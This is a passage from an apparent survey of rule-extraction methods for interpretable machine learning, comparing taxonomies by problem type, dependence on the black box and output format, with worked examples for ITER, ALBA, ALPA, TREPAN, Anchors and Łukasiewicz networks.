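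The extraction is pedagogical towards the final SVM, but it requires the predictions of every member. Someone who can query only the committee as a whole would instead have to relabel the shares with the committee's decisions and learn rules from the original features. That procedure would also be pedagogical, although its rules would explain something different.

### The case for leaving the taxonomy unchanged

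Martens and colleagues write that most pedagogical algorithms "lend themselves very easily to rule extraction from other machine learning algorithms". On this view, the ADT taxonomy already covers every ensemble, because any ensemble can label cases.

*Comprehensible software fault and effort prediction* (2015) used one pedagogical algorithm, ALPA, to extract trees from both random forests and SVMs for regression. The trees explained most of the models' predictions and, to the researchers' surprise, were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data.

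The argument is right about coverage, and it settles the matter for mixed committees. But a class that includes methods for every ensemble does not help anyone choose among the methods for a particular ensemble. For example, nine of the 12 methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues compared used only the forest's predictions in that study. The argument also does not help with methods that inspect the trees, which make up most of the literature on forests. In Haddouchi and Berrado's survey, only 13% of the methods that explain a trained forest were model-agnostic, meaning that they work on any type of model. The true share is probably higher, because Haddouchi and Berrado searched for papers that mention random forests and would have missed many general methods.

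### Taxonomies made for random forests

Haddouchi and Berrado reviewed 59 papers and classified the methods along seven axes. Four come from general surveys of explainable AI: the stage at which the explanation arises, the type of problem, the input and the output. They added three of their own:

- objective: an overview of the whole forest, an explanation of one prediction, the discovery of patterns in the data, or a mixture
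- methodology: reducing the number of trees, extracting rules, measuring the influence of features, comparing similar cases, providing a ready-made interface, or a mixture
- implementation: the programming language of the published code

The objective axis fills a gap, because the ADT taxonomy assumes that the user wants rules for the whole model. Almost 40% of the methods in the survey extract rules, and around 60% of those serve all three objectives. The implementation axis matters in practice, because Mairhöfer and colleagues had to retrieve inTrees, SIRUS and node harvest from an archive after the main library of R packages had removed all three.

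None of the seven axes covers fidelity or the ADT taxonomy's other measures of rule quality, and the output axis has a single value, text, for every kind of rule. Haddouchi and Berrado do not use translucency and distinguish only between model-specific and model-agnostic methods.

None of the axes separates methods that keep the ensemble's vote from methods that remove it. The class for reducing the number of trees includes both methods that drop weak trees and a method by Van Assche and Blockeel that builds a single tree to approximate the whole ensemble. A forest cut from 100 trees to 10 still votes, so the other trees can outvote a rule taken from one of them, whereas every path in a single tree is a rule of the model.

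## Classifying by scope

The schemes for SVMs and random forests repair the ADT taxonomy by replacing some of its criteria or adding new ones. A simpler alternative keeps only criteria that sort methods and leaves the grading of results to a separate evaluation. It has three criteria:

- scope: the type of problem, usually classification or regression
- dependence: what the method needs from the black box
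- output format: the language of the result, such as if-then rules or a tree

Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues (2022), in *Hypercube-Based Methods for Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, use nearly the same three dimensions, taken from earlier work: the learning tasks a method supports, the models it supports and the shape of its output. They call these dimensions orthogonal, meaning that a method's place on one does not determine its place on the others. They treat readability, fidelity and predictive performance separately, as measures of quality.

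The scheme probably comes from a research group at K.U.Leuven in Belgium. *Using rule extraction to improve the comprehensibility of predictive models*, a 2006 report by Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen, gives a formal definition of rule extraction and a taxonomy of the algorithms. Its abstract lists the criteria for evaluating the algorithms separately from the taxonomy. Two years later, Martens and colleagues, who included all three, started from the ADT criteria but gave scope its own column in their table of algorithms.

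The five algorithms in that table that handle regression are CART, ANN-DT, G-REX, ITER and Minerva. All five are pedagogical and also handle classification. The three decompositional methods handle only classification. They depend on the boundary between two classes, which a model that predicts a number does not have. However, REFANN, which Setiono, Leow and Zurada published in 2002, is a decompositional method for regression. It replaces the curved activation function of each hidden unit in a neural network with a few straight pieces, so the network's output is a linear formula within each resulting region of the input space.

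### Why regression is not classification with more classes

One could treat every number a model can predict as a class of its own. The trouble starts with fidelity. Here a model predicts four temperatures, and two invented rule sets try to reproduce them:

| Model | Rule set A | Rule set B |
|---|---|---|
| 20.3 | 20 | 20.3 |
| 21.1 | 21 | 21.1 |
| 24.8 | 25 | 24.8 |
| 30.2 | 30 | 50.2 |

If fidelity is the share of identical outputs, A scores 0% and B scores 75%. Yet A is never off by more than 0.3 degrees, while B is wrong by 20 degrees on the last case. For regression, fidelity therefore has to measure the size of the differences, for example with the mean absolute error:

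(1/n) · Σ |R(x) − f(x)|

This gives 0.2 for A and 5 for B, and lower is better. The result is in the units of the prediction, so an error of 0.2 may be tiny for a temperature and huge for an interest rate. The R² score removes the units by comparing the squared differences with the spread of the model's own predictions:

R² = 1 − Σ (R(x) − f(x))² / Σ (f(x) − average of f)²

A perfect copy of the model scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the model's average scores 0. Rule set A scores 0.997 and rule set B scores −5.5. Sabbatini and colleagues recommend scoring the rules with the same measure the user applied to the black box.

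Accuracy changes in the same way, and the two errors limit each other. If the rules differ from the model by 2 degrees on average, and the model differs from the true temperatures by 3 degrees on average, the rules differ from the true temperatures by between 1 and 5 degrees on average.

Learning the rules is a problem too. C4.5 chooses its splits by entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes in a group are:

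Entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of the group that belongs to each class. In a group of 100 different temperatures, each class has one member, so the entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.64. Any split into two groups of 50 lowers it to log₂ 50, about 5.64, so separating the 50 coldest cases from the 50 warmest gains exactly as much as dividing them at random. CART avoids this problem in regression by measuring how widely the numbers in each group spread around their average.

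Dividing the temperatures into bands, such as 20–25 and 25–30, would make a classification method usable. But the method would then treat 24.9 and 25.1 as different, 20.1 and 24.9 as the same, and an error of five bands as no worse than an error of one.

### Growing boxes with ITER

Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen (2006), in *ITER*, presented a pedagogical method designed for regression. It covers the input space with hypercubes, which in this literature are boxes with one interval for each feature. The sides need not be equal. The method works roughly as follows:

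1. Choose one or more random points and treat each as a tiny box.
2. Next to every side of every box, take a thin strip, generate random cases in it and ask the black box for its predictions.
3. Find the strip whose average prediction is closest to the average in the adjacent box.
4. If the difference is within a chosen tolerance, add the strip to the box. If not, start a new box in a part of the space that no box covers yet.
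5. Repeat until the boxes cover the whole space or the method reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
6. Turn each box into a rule that predicts the average for that box.

With a single feature, the boxes are just intervals. Take a black box that computes f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 5, with strips of width 1 and a tolerance of 6.5. Its average prediction in each strip is:

| Strip | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
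|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of f | 0.33 | 2.33 | 6.33 | 12.33 | 20.33 |

To keep the example short, let the first box be the whole strip from 0 to 1. The next strip differs from it by 2, so the box grows to 0–2 and its average rises to 1.33. The strip from 2 to 3 differs by 5, which is still within the tolerance, and the box grows to 0–3 with an average of 3. The strip from 3 to 4 differs by 9.33, so the box stops there. A new box at 3–4 cannot grow either, because the last strip differs from it by 8. ITER ends with three rules:

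- if x is between 0 and 3, predict 3
- if x is between 3 and 4, predict 12.33
- if x is between 4 and 5, predict 20.33

The intervals are narrower where the curve is steeper. On average, the rules differ from the black box by about 2.2.

A different starting point leads to different rules. If the first box is the strip from 3 to 4, the strip on its left differs by only 6, so the box grows to 2–4, with an average of 9.33, and stops there because neither neighbour is close enough. The remaining boxes are 0–2 and 4–5, and the average difference from the black box is about 2.1. A user who runs ITER twice on the same model may therefore get two rule sets that are about equally faithful but divide the feature in different places.

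The tolerance does not limit the error on individual cases, because ITER compares only averages. If predictions in one strip vary between −10 and 10 but average 0, ITER will merge the strip with a neighbour where every prediction is 0. Sabbatini and colleagues consider this comparison unsuitable for boxes in which the predictions vary widely. Their alternative fits a linear formula to each box and merges two boxes only if a single formula for both has a mean absolute error no larger than the average of the two separate errors.

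A linear formula can be much more accurate than a constant. Between 2 and 4, the constant 9.33 differs from x² by 3.0 on average, while 6x − 8.67 differs by only 0.26. GridREx, a later hypercube method, produces linear formulas. However, the merging test is strict. If both boxes hold the same number of cases and each formula minimises this average error, a single formula for the merged box can at best match the error of two separate ones, so boxes along a curve will rarely merge.

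More features make the search harder, because a box with 20 features has 40 sides, each with a strip to examine in every round. Sabbatini and colleagues concede that no method can meet every aim at once, such as covering the whole space, using few boxes and keeping errors small, especially when there are many features. Some methods ignore regions without training examples, and others stop after a fixed number of rounds. Either choice can leave a new case without a prediction.

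Huysmans and colleagues report that ITER's rules performed well compared with CART regression trees and several other techniques. CART is a sensible comparison because it also divides the input space into boxes, although it starts with the whole space and splits it.

### Hypercubes for classification

Hypercube methods have a reputation for being specific to regression. Sabbatini and colleagues argue that only two parts of such a method depend on the type of problem, and that both are easy to replace:

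| | Regression with constant outputs | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes are similar if | their average predictions differ by less than the tolerance | their most frequent class is the same |
| Error of the rules | mean absolute error | share of wrong classes |

Their error formula compares the rules with the expected outputs in a data set, so it measures fidelity only if the black box supplied those outputs.

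The earlier example shows how small the change is. Let the black box answer "high" when x² is above 10 and "low" otherwise, so that its answer changes at x = 3.16. The first three strips are entirely low. In the strip from 3 to 4, 84% of the answers are high, and the last strip is entirely high. Growing boxes by their most frequent class gives two rules:

- if x is between 0 and 3, low
- if x is between 3 and 5, high

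The rules are wrong about the model only between 3 and 3.16. If all values of x are equally common, their fidelity is 96.8%.

The argument is convincing for hypercubes, but it makes scope a less stable label than it appears. Martens and colleagues list ITER under both classification and regression. Sabbatini and colleagues list it only under regression, in the paper that argues for the wider use. The first label seems to describe what the algorithm can do with a small change, and the second what its designers built it for. A table of methods should make clear which of the two it records.

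TREPAN poses a similar problem. Both papers list it under classification, and Martens and colleagues add that it is limited to problems with two classes. But Craven also applied TREPAN to networks trained for regression. Adapting it to regression requires deciding which numerical predictions count as the same, because its test for a leaf counts cases of the same class. Switching between a most frequent class and an average is therefore not enough.

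Input type also limits where a method applies. Sabbatini and colleagues mention that some algorithms need continuous, categorical or binary data, but their three dimensions record this only indirectly, through the conditions in the rules. ITER grows intervals, so it needs features whose values have an order. It can extend an age range from 30–40 to 30–45, but it can't do the same for marital status, because values like "married" and "widowed" have no order. Scope would be more useful if it covered inputs as well as output.

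### Predictive and descriptive rules

The full title of the ITER paper describes the method as an algorithm for "predictive regression rule extraction". In data mining, predictive methods learn a model that gives an output for new cases, while descriptive methods look for patterns without a particular output to predict. Martens and colleagues use "predictive" in this sense when they call the SVM a predictive technique.

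"If the applicant rents and has no savings, reject" is a predictive rule, since the bank has to decide about every applicant. A descriptive method might find that 80% of applicants who rent and are under 25 have no savings. The method was not set up to predict savings, and it doesn't need to provide a rule for applicants who own a house.

A set of predictive rules needs an answer for every case, often from a default rule, and a way to settle conflicts when two rules apply. Descriptive rules need neither, because each can stand alone. Each of Thrun's rules for the robot arm comes with a proof, but together they leave many positions uncovered. To replace the network, they would need a default rule for those positions, and that rule would be unproven.

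Most rule extraction is predictive, even though the extracted rules also describe a model, because fidelity can be measured only if the rules produce outputs. The distinction between predictive and descriptive rules is therefore of little use for telling extraction methods apart. It is more useful for separating rule extraction from the search for patterns in raw data.

### Whole models and single cases

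Surveys of explainable AI often use "scope" differently, to mean whether an explanation is global or local. Global rules describe the model's behaviour over the whole input space, while a local rule explains its output for one case. TREPAN and ITER are both global, although TREPAN is for classification and ITER is for regression.

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, is a local method for classifiers. It looks for conditions that are enough to keep the model's answer the same:

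1. Start from the case to explain and an empty rule.
2. Add conditions that are true of that case, one at a time.
3. For each candidate rule, generate cases that meet its conditions and ask the black box to classify them.
4. Accept a rule if the method is confident that a high share of those cases, for example 95%, receive the same class as the original.
5. Among the acceptable rules, prefer the one that covers the most cases.

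Consider again the three-tree loan forest and the 40-year-old applicant it accepted. She had never defaulted, and the forest rejects only if at least two trees do. Assume that all 64 combinations of answers to the six questions are equally common. The condition "25 or older" guarantees that the second tree accepts, so the forest can reject only when the other two trees both do. This happens in 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of cases. The condition therefore preserves the answer in 93.75% of cases, just short of the required 95%. A second condition is enough:

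- if the applicant is 25 or older and has never defaulted, accept

This rule always agrees with the forest and covers 16 of the 64 combinations. It gives no information about the other 48, including those of a rejected 22-year-old. Anchors would have to search again to explain his case.

Global rules can also explain single cases, since a user can look up the rule that applies. But if a global rule set has 94% fidelity, in 6% of cases the rule explains a decision that the model did not make. Building a global set from local rules requires collecting rules for many cases, resolving their conflicts and finding which cases they don't cover.

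"Scope" can also suggest the range of models a method works on, which belongs under dependence. The title of *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* keeps these meanings apart by using "global" and "model agnostic" as separate labels. The study compares if-then rules from five methods that fit both. Four familiar methods show why one label cannot stand in for another:

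| Method | Type of problem | Global or local | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | classification | global | any classifier |
| ITER | regression, as published | global | any regression model |
| Fung's method | classification | global | linear classifiers |
| Anchors | classification | local | any classifier |

TREPAN and Anchors differ only in the third column, and TREPAN and Fung's method differ only in the last. The terms are clearest if "scope" refers only to the type of problem, and "global" and "local" refer to whether the rules explain the whole model or a single case. For instance, one could extend Anchors to regression by treating a prediction as unchanged while it stays within a tolerance. This would widen its scope, but each rule would still explain only one case.

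## Classifying by dependence on the black box

A method's dependence is what it needs from the black box to run. The method may need access, such as the ability to query the model or a copy of its weights. It may also need the model to have a certain property, such as a flat boundary between the classes.

Suppose a bank rents a credit model from a supplier and, for each applicant whose details it submits, receives only "accept" or "reject". The bank can run TREPAN with its own customer records, because TREPAN needs only predicted classes from the model. It cannot run SVM+Prototypes, even if the model is an SVM, because that method needs the support vectors, which the supplier does not disclose.

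### What a method needs, reads and serves

Translucency describes which parts of a model a method examines, dependence describes what the method requires, and portability describes how many types of model it works on. The three are often related, because a method that ignores a model's internals usually needs only the model's outputs and so works on many types. Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *Untying Black Boxes with Clustering-Based Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, treat this as a general rule. They say that decompositional methods apply only to some black boxes, while pedagogical methods work on models of any type or complexity.

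Fung's method shows how easily the terms run together. Martens and colleagues call it decompositional because it needs a linear boundary. That is a reason of dependence, and it does not settle translucency, because a program can find a flat boundary without looking inside the model. Take two features and a boundary where 2x₁ + x₂ = 4:

1. Set x₂ to 0 and query the model at different values of x₁, halving the interval each time, until it is clear that the answer changes at x₁ = 2.
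2. Set x₁ to 0 and find in the same way that the answer changes at x₂ = 4.
3. Draw the line through (2, 0) and (0, 4).

Fung's method could then place its boxes under this line as usual. The whole procedure would be pedagogical, but it would still work only for linear classifiers.

Re-RX, from 2006, is a pedagogical method, but unusually, it starts by training and pruning a neural network. It then builds rules using only the features left after pruning and the training cases that the pruned network classifies correctly. Martens and colleagues expect it to work easily on SVMs, though this would require another way to discard features. The method also needs the true labels to determine which cases the model classified correctly.

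Portability is closer to dependence, but it only counts the types of model a method works on, while dependence explains why the method works on those types. REFANN and inTrees each work on one family of models, REFANN because it needs a network with one hidden layer and inTrees because it needs the paths of decision trees. Portability also doesn't cover how much access to the model a method needs. A method may work on networks, SVMs and forests and still be useless to the bank if it needs more than the model's "accept" or "reject".

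### An order of requirements

The order below does not come from a published taxonomy. It runs roughly from the requirement that most users can meet to the one that fewest can:

| Requirement | Example | Who cannot use the method |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for chosen inputs | TREPAN | someone with only a record of past decisions |
| Confidence scores | ALPA | someone who receives only classes |
| Named parts of the model | ALBA, which needs support vectors | someone without a copy of the model, or with another type of model |
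| A particular architecture | REFANN, which needs one hidden layer | someone with a deeper network |
| A special way of training | Łukasiewicz networks | someone whose model is already trained |

Some methods need only a record of the model's past decisions. For example, a user can train C4.5 on the recorded cases and the model's outputs, without running the model on any new cases.

The first three rows are levels of access, and a complete copy of a model normally provides all three. Architecture and training are conditions on the model and can combine with any level of access, so a full entry for a method may list more than one requirement. Fung's method, for example, needs the position of the boundary, which must also be flat.

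An algorithm's need for data is separate from its dependence on the black box, because the user supplies the data. Sabbatini and Calegari write that ITER imposes no constraint on the "nature, structure, or training" of the black box, but they also list the training data among ITER's inputs. A user who can query a model but has no example inputs would have to supply at least a plausible range for every feature.

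REFANN's restriction to one hidden layer follows from its use of straight pieces in place of each hidden unit's curve. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit, whose output is 10·tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A crude version with three pieces gives these rules:

- if x is below −1, predict −10
- if x is between −1 and 1, predict 10x
- if x is above 1, predict 10

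The errors are largest at the bends. At x = 1, the network outputs 7.6, while the rules predict 10. Better-placed pieces would reduce the gap.

With one hidden layer, every unit receives a weighted sum of the inputs, so each bend is a single linear condition on them. Five hidden units with three pieces each produce at most 3⁵ = 243 combinations. In a second hidden layer, the position of each bend would depend on which piece every earlier unit is on, and five more units would raise the limit to 59,049 combinations. The arithmetic would still work, much as EC-DT's does for several layers of ReLU units. The restriction to one hidden layer therefore applies to REFANN as published, and someone could probably relax it, but the method would then produce many more rules.

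### ALBA and ALPA: two ways to find the boundary

Rules are hardest to learn near the black box's decision boundary, where similar cases receive different labels. ALBA and ALPA generate extra cases there and use the black box to label them. This is a form of active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which cases to have labelled.

Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) designed ALBA for SVMs:

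1. Train an SVM and replace the labels of the training examples with its predictions.
2. Take the support vectors, which typically lie close to the boundary.
3. Generate extra cases near them.
4. Let the SVM label these cases.
5. Train a rule learner, such as C4.5 or RIPPER, on the enlarged data.

*Decompositional rule extraction from support vector machines by active learning* reports that ALBA made the rules more accurate and easier to understand in experiments on several public data sets. The title places ALBA among the decompositional methods. But ALBA writes no rule for any single support vector, so "eclectic" fits it better, as it does Barakat and Diederich's 2005 method. ALBA's dependence on the black box is much easier to state than its category, since it needs an SVM and access to the support vectors.

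*Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015) introduced ALPA, which looks for training cases on which the black box has low confidence. For random forests, *Comprehensible software fault and effort prediction* describes roughly this procedure:

1. Replace the labels of the training cases with the forest's predictions.
2. For each case, take the share of trees that vote for its class and subtract the largest share for any other class.
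3. Choose a few cases for which the difference is smallest.
4. Generate new cases on the lines between them.
5. Let the forest label the new cases, and train C4.5 on all the data.

If 52 of 100 trees vote to accept an applicant and 48 vote to reject her, the difference between the vote shares is 0.04. A vote of 95 to 5 gives a difference of 0.90. Suppose the forest is almost evenly split on two applicants, one aged 24 with an income of 18,000 and the other aged 40 with an income of 30,000. A new case halfway between them is 32 years old and earns 24,000.

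A case created between two uncertain cases may lie far from the boundary if the boundary is curved. If a forest accepts everything inside a circle and rejects everything outside, two opposite points on the circle are both uncertain, but the point halfway between them is the centre, where the forest's prediction is probably clearest. Joining only uncertain cases that are close together would reduce this problem.

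Regression has no class boundary, so the regression version of ALPA generates cases near confident predictions, which keeps it away from outliers.

The 2015 paper tested ALPA on 25 data sets with neural networks, SVMs and random forests. It reports that the rules explained the models well and that ALPA significantly outperformed traditional rule learners in accuracy and fidelity.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, reviewed 21 earlier methods and found three faults in ALPA's evaluation. It did not compare ALPA with other extraction methods, it did not tune the direct learners, and it matched the size of the rule sets to a baseline whose size was not limited. A large, untuned tree tends to fit noise in its training data, so it is fairly easy to beat.

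Arzamasov and colleagues ran experiments on 30 data sets, training on samples of only 100 or 400 cases. In several setups, they limited trees to eight leaves and rule lists to eight rules. Most of the case generators from earlier research did not, on average, make the rules more accurate once rule size was controlled. This finding concerns the generators as a group, so it does not show that ALPA's generator fails, but it suggests that the gains reported for extra cases depend partly on letting the rules grow.

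Using confidence scores instead of support vectors greatly widened the range of models the method could handle, and may also have improved the search on SVMs. Suppose an SVM with one feature has its boundary at 0 and its margin, the zone it tries to keep clear of examples, runs from −1 to 1. A positive training example at −3 is on the wrong side, so it becomes a support vector even though it is far from the boundary. ALBA may generate cases around −3, where the SVM's answer does not change. ALPA can rank examples by the absolute value of the SVM's raw score, and would start with those near 0. This difference could matter quite a lot when the classes overlap heavily.

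The 2015 paper describes ALPA as applicable to any black box, but Arzamasov and colleagues call probability scores "essential" for ALPA's generator. A bank that receives only "accept" or "reject" cannot rank its applicants by confidence, so it could run TREPAN but not ALPA, even though both are pedagogical.

The bank could still search for the boundary without confidence scores, but this would take more queries. It could start with one accepted and one rejected applicant, query the case halfway between them, and keep the half in which the answer changes. If the features are numerical, ten queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original length. Finding 1,000 boundary cases this way takes 10,000 queries, while ALPA needs one score for each training case.

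### Networks built to be read

At the far end of the order are networks that someone designs to be readable before training them. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1:

- "not x" is 1 − x
- "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1)
- "x or y" is min(1, x + y)

A unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. With two inputs x and y, each with a weight of 1, it computes exactly "x and y" if the bias is −1 and "x or y" if the bias is 0. For inputs of 0.7 and 0.6, the "and" unit produces 0.3 and the "or" unit produces 1.

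A unit of any size matches one of these formulas exactly if all its weights are −1, 0 or 1 and its bias is either 1 minus the number of positive weights, for "and", or the number of negative weights, for "or". A negative weight puts "not" in front of its input, and a weight of 0 removes the input. If every unit meets these conditions, substituting the formulas into one another, layer by layer, gives a formula that equals the network's output on every input. If a unit doesn't meet them, Leandro's procedure splits it into smaller units in every valid way and keeps the closest match, so the formula becomes an approximation.

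Ordinary training produces weights such as 0.37, which is why these networks need special training. Leandro compared three ways of reaching whole numbers, each with ten runs on six data sets:

- Levenberg–Marquardt training, a fast optimisation method, combined with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. This succeeded in every run on one data set, in six to nine runs on four others, and in none on breast cancer.
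- Straight-through estimation, in which the network computes with rounded weights while training adjusts unrounded copies. This always produces whole numbers, but the units often need the approximate procedure.
- Proximal regularisation, which penalises weights that are not −1, 0 or 1. This also always produces whole numbers, but on five of the six data sets the networks collapsed to a constant answer.

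The shortcut connections also help because the unit that joins a shortcut to the main path always has two weights of 1. A bias of −1 therefore makes it an exact "and", and a bias of 0 makes it an exact "or", whatever the layer before it computes. However, "A and B" is of little use to a reader if A stands for a layer that nobody can read.

The clearest success was on MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots. One run produced the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which presumably refers to an octagonal body and a blue jacket. This formula classified 97.2% of test cases correctly, but the average over ten runs was 71.4%.

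The remaining 2.8% is more likely due to the network missing part of the rule that defines MONK-3 than to noise in the labels, which is Leandro's explanation. The rule also accepts any robot with a green jacket and a sword, and 12 of the 432 test cases (2.8%) are octagonal robots of this kind. The formula reproduces the network perfectly, including this omission.

A second formula, for heart disease, uses only 5 of 22 features. Leandro reports that it classified 85.0% of 61 test patients correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the results table for the same training method, where all ten runs on these data scored 60.0%. The Levenberg–Marquardt networks averaged 57.0%, which is worse than always giving the same answer. Guaranteeing a readable network can evidently reduce accuracy a lot.

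Leandro presents the exact reading as an advantage over extraction after training, which he says leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". Many methods do leave such a gap, but EC-DT and born-again trees do not, and their drawback is their size.

It is doubtful whether reading such a network counts as extraction from a black box. The procedure is fully decompositional, since it writes a formula for each unit and combines them. But when every unit meets the conditions, the network is already a formula in another notation, so there is no black box to explain. A hospital could not use the method on a network it had already trained. It could train a Łukasiewicz network on the old network's predictions, but it would then need to measure how well the new network imitates the old one. The method would then be pedagogical with respect to the old network, since it would need only that network's predictions.

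### Whether a yes-or-no label is enough

Many surveys classify methods only as model-agnostic or model-specific, but "model-specific" covers methods with very different requirements. Someone with an SVM can use ALBA on it, cannot use REFANN, and would have to train a new model to use Leandro's Łukasiewicz networks.

These differences do not matter to a user with only query access, such as the bank, because none of the three methods will run on a rented model. The bank can see this immediately from a yes-or-no label, whereas with a detailed list of requirements it would have to work out which ones it can meet.

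This is a good argument for a yes-or-no label, but not for the usual one, because ALPA is model-agnostic by the ordinary definition and the bank still cannot run it. A label showing whether a method can run on class labels alone would be more useful to the bank. TREPAN would get a "yes" and ALPA a "no", and the missing requirement could be listed beside each "no" for readers who have more access.

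A "yes" doesn't indicate how many queries the method needs. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases for each split, so it could need several thousand queries to grow a tree of about ten splits, even though some cases serve more than one split. The method could be impractical for the bank if the supplier charges for each query or allows only a few hundred a day.

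## Classifying by output format

The ADT taxonomy covers output format under expressive power. The usual names for formats describe either the conditions inside a rule ("M-of-N", "fuzzy") or how the rules fit together ("tree", "table"). *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2022) calls these the microlevel and the macrolevel. TREPAN produces a tree with M-of-N conditions, so describing its format fully requires both names.

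### Conditions inside a rule

A bank that extracts rules from a credit model might obtain any of these:

- propositional rule: if the applicant owns property and has been a client for more than 3 years, accept
- M-of-N rule: if at least 2 of (owns property, high savings, client for more than 3 years), accept
- oblique rule: if savings + 0.5 × income − debt is above 10,000, accept
- fuzzy rule: if income is high and debt is low, accept
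- first-order rule: if the applicant has a guarantor who has never defaulted, accept

A propositional rule compares each feature with a fixed value, a range or a set of values. ITER's hypercubes are propositional rules with one range per feature. Martens and colleagues allow M-of-N rules to use "exactly M" and "at most M" as well as "at least M".

An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Sabbatini and Calegari think that readers pay a high price for this, because people can judge an object by its weight or its position but not by a linear combination of the two. The price may be lower when several rules share the same sum. Martens and colleagues print a credit-scoring example from Re-RX in which four branches all use

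savings + 1.11 × income − 38,249.74 × insurance − 0.46 × debt

and only the threshold for a good applicant changes. It is lowest, at −1,939,300, for two or more applicants who own real estate, and highest, at −1,256,900, for a single applicant who does not. A credit officer can see that the rules are strictest with single applicants without property, even if the sum itself means little to her.

Fuzzy rules replace fixed limits with words that apply to a degree. Suppose a rule accepts applicants with high income and low debt. "High income" applies to degree 0 at 20,000 and rises evenly to 1 at 40,000, while "low debt" falls evenly from 1 at 5,000 to 0 at 15,000. For an applicant who earns 34,000 and owes 11,000, the degrees are 0.7 for high income and 0.4 for low debt. A common convention is to take the smaller degree, so the rule supports acceptance to degree 0.4. Martens and colleagues write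 that such everyday words are easier for people to interpret. Sabbatini and Calegari consider fuzzy rules far less readable than plain ones, because the reader has to know what each word means, assign the degrees and calculate the result. Each view seems right about a different task, since the rule is easy to read but hard to apply by hand.

The guarantor rule is first-order because it refers to another person. It works for any number of guarantors, whereas a propositional version needs a ready-made feature such as "has a guarantor who has never defaulted". First-order extraction is rare, but in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Van Assche and Blockeel learn a single first-order model that approximates an ensemble of such models.

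### Lists, trees, tables and automata

The same propositional rules can take several shapes. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, use an example in which a bank accepts applicants with high savings, and also those who own property and have been clients for more than 3 years. As a list with a default answer, this is:

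- if savings are high, accept
- if the applicant owns property and has been a client for more than 3 years, accept
- otherwise, reject

As a decision tree, it starts with one question and branches according to the answer:

- high savings: accept
- low savings:
  - no property: reject
  - owns property:
    - client for 3 years or less: reject
    - client for more than 3 years: accept

As a decision table, with a dash where a feature makes no difference, it becomes:

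| Savings | Owns property | Years as client | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | – | – | accept |
| low | no | – | reject |
| low | yes | 3 or less | reject |
| low | yes | more than 3 | accept |

Mues and colleagues put the same rules in columns rather than rows. A table with every combination of feature values would need eight rules. Merging rules that differ only in an irrelevant feature leaves four if savings come first and five if property comes first, so the order of the features affects the table's size.

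A finite automaton suits a model that reads a sequence, such as a customer's monthly payments. Suppose a bank blocks a credit card after two missed payments in a row. The automaton has three states: "up to date", "one missed" and "blocked". A missed payment moves the customer one state closer to "blocked", a payment on time moves her from "one missed" back to "up to date", and no payment moves her out of "blocked".

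### What conversion costs

Converting a tree into propositional rules takes little work because each leaf becomes one rule, but the rules may contain unnecessary conditions. The last leaf of the tree above gives "if savings are low and the applicant owns property and has been a client for more than 3 years, accept". A reader might conclude that low savings help, although the bank would also accept the same applicant with high savings.

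M-of-N rules are more expensive to convert. Martens and colleagues give the example of 2-of-(a, not b, c), which is equivalent to three conjunctions:

- a and not b
- a and c
- not b and c

In general, "at least M of N" becomes N!/(M!(N − M)!) conjunctions, so 5-of-10 becomes 252 rules with five conditions each. The rules overlap, and an applicant who meets all ten conditions satisfies every rule, but none is superfluous because an applicant who meets exactly five satisfies only one.

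A tree would avoid this overlap but would need 462 leaves. A decision diagram, which is like a tree except that its branches can rejoin, needs only 30 internal nodes because each node represents only how many conditions the applicant has met and failed so far. The decision stays open while she has met at most four and failed at most five, which gives 5 × 6 = 30 combinations.

Mues and colleagues tested tables and diagrams on rules that earlier work had extracted from neural networks. One network used data from a Benelux financial institution, with 3,123 cases and 33 inputs, and yielded five rules and a default. Merging columns reduced the complete table for these rules from 192 columns to 14, and the table for German credit data from 6,600 to 11. In the Benelux table, the same block of four columns appears twice, once for short cash loans and once for second-hand cars. A diagram includes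 the block only once, so it has 9 internal nodes, compared with 12 for the equivalent tree, but for the German data the diagram had no fewer nodes than the tree.

An oblique rule on continuous features generally has no exact propositional form of finite size, for the same reason that Fung's boxes never fill the space below a slanted boundary. Suppose income and savings each range from 0 to 100,000, and the bank accepts if their sum is above 100,000. Ten rules, one for each income band of 10,000, can approximate this boundary as a staircase. For the band from 40,000 to 50,000, the rule is:

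- if income is between 40,000 and 50,000 and savings are above 55,000, accept

This rule misses an applicant with an income of 49,000 and savings of 53,000, whose total is 102,000. If applicants are spread evenly, the ten rules differ from the oblique rule on 2.5% of cases, and a hundred rules would differ on 0.25%.

On true-or-false features, the conversion can be exact in both directions. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, the bank's policy from the table is also an oblique rule:

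- if 2 × (high savings) + (owns property) + (client for more than 3 years) is at least 2, accept

The number of rules needed to replace the credit card automaton depends on the length of the history. Over 12 months, 11 rules cover every pair of neighbouring months, and over 60 months it takes 59. No finite list of such rules covers histories of every length. Other automata require many more rules. The two-state automaton that checks for an even number of 1s corresponds to 2,048 conjunctions for a sequence of 12 items.

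### Algorithm or last step

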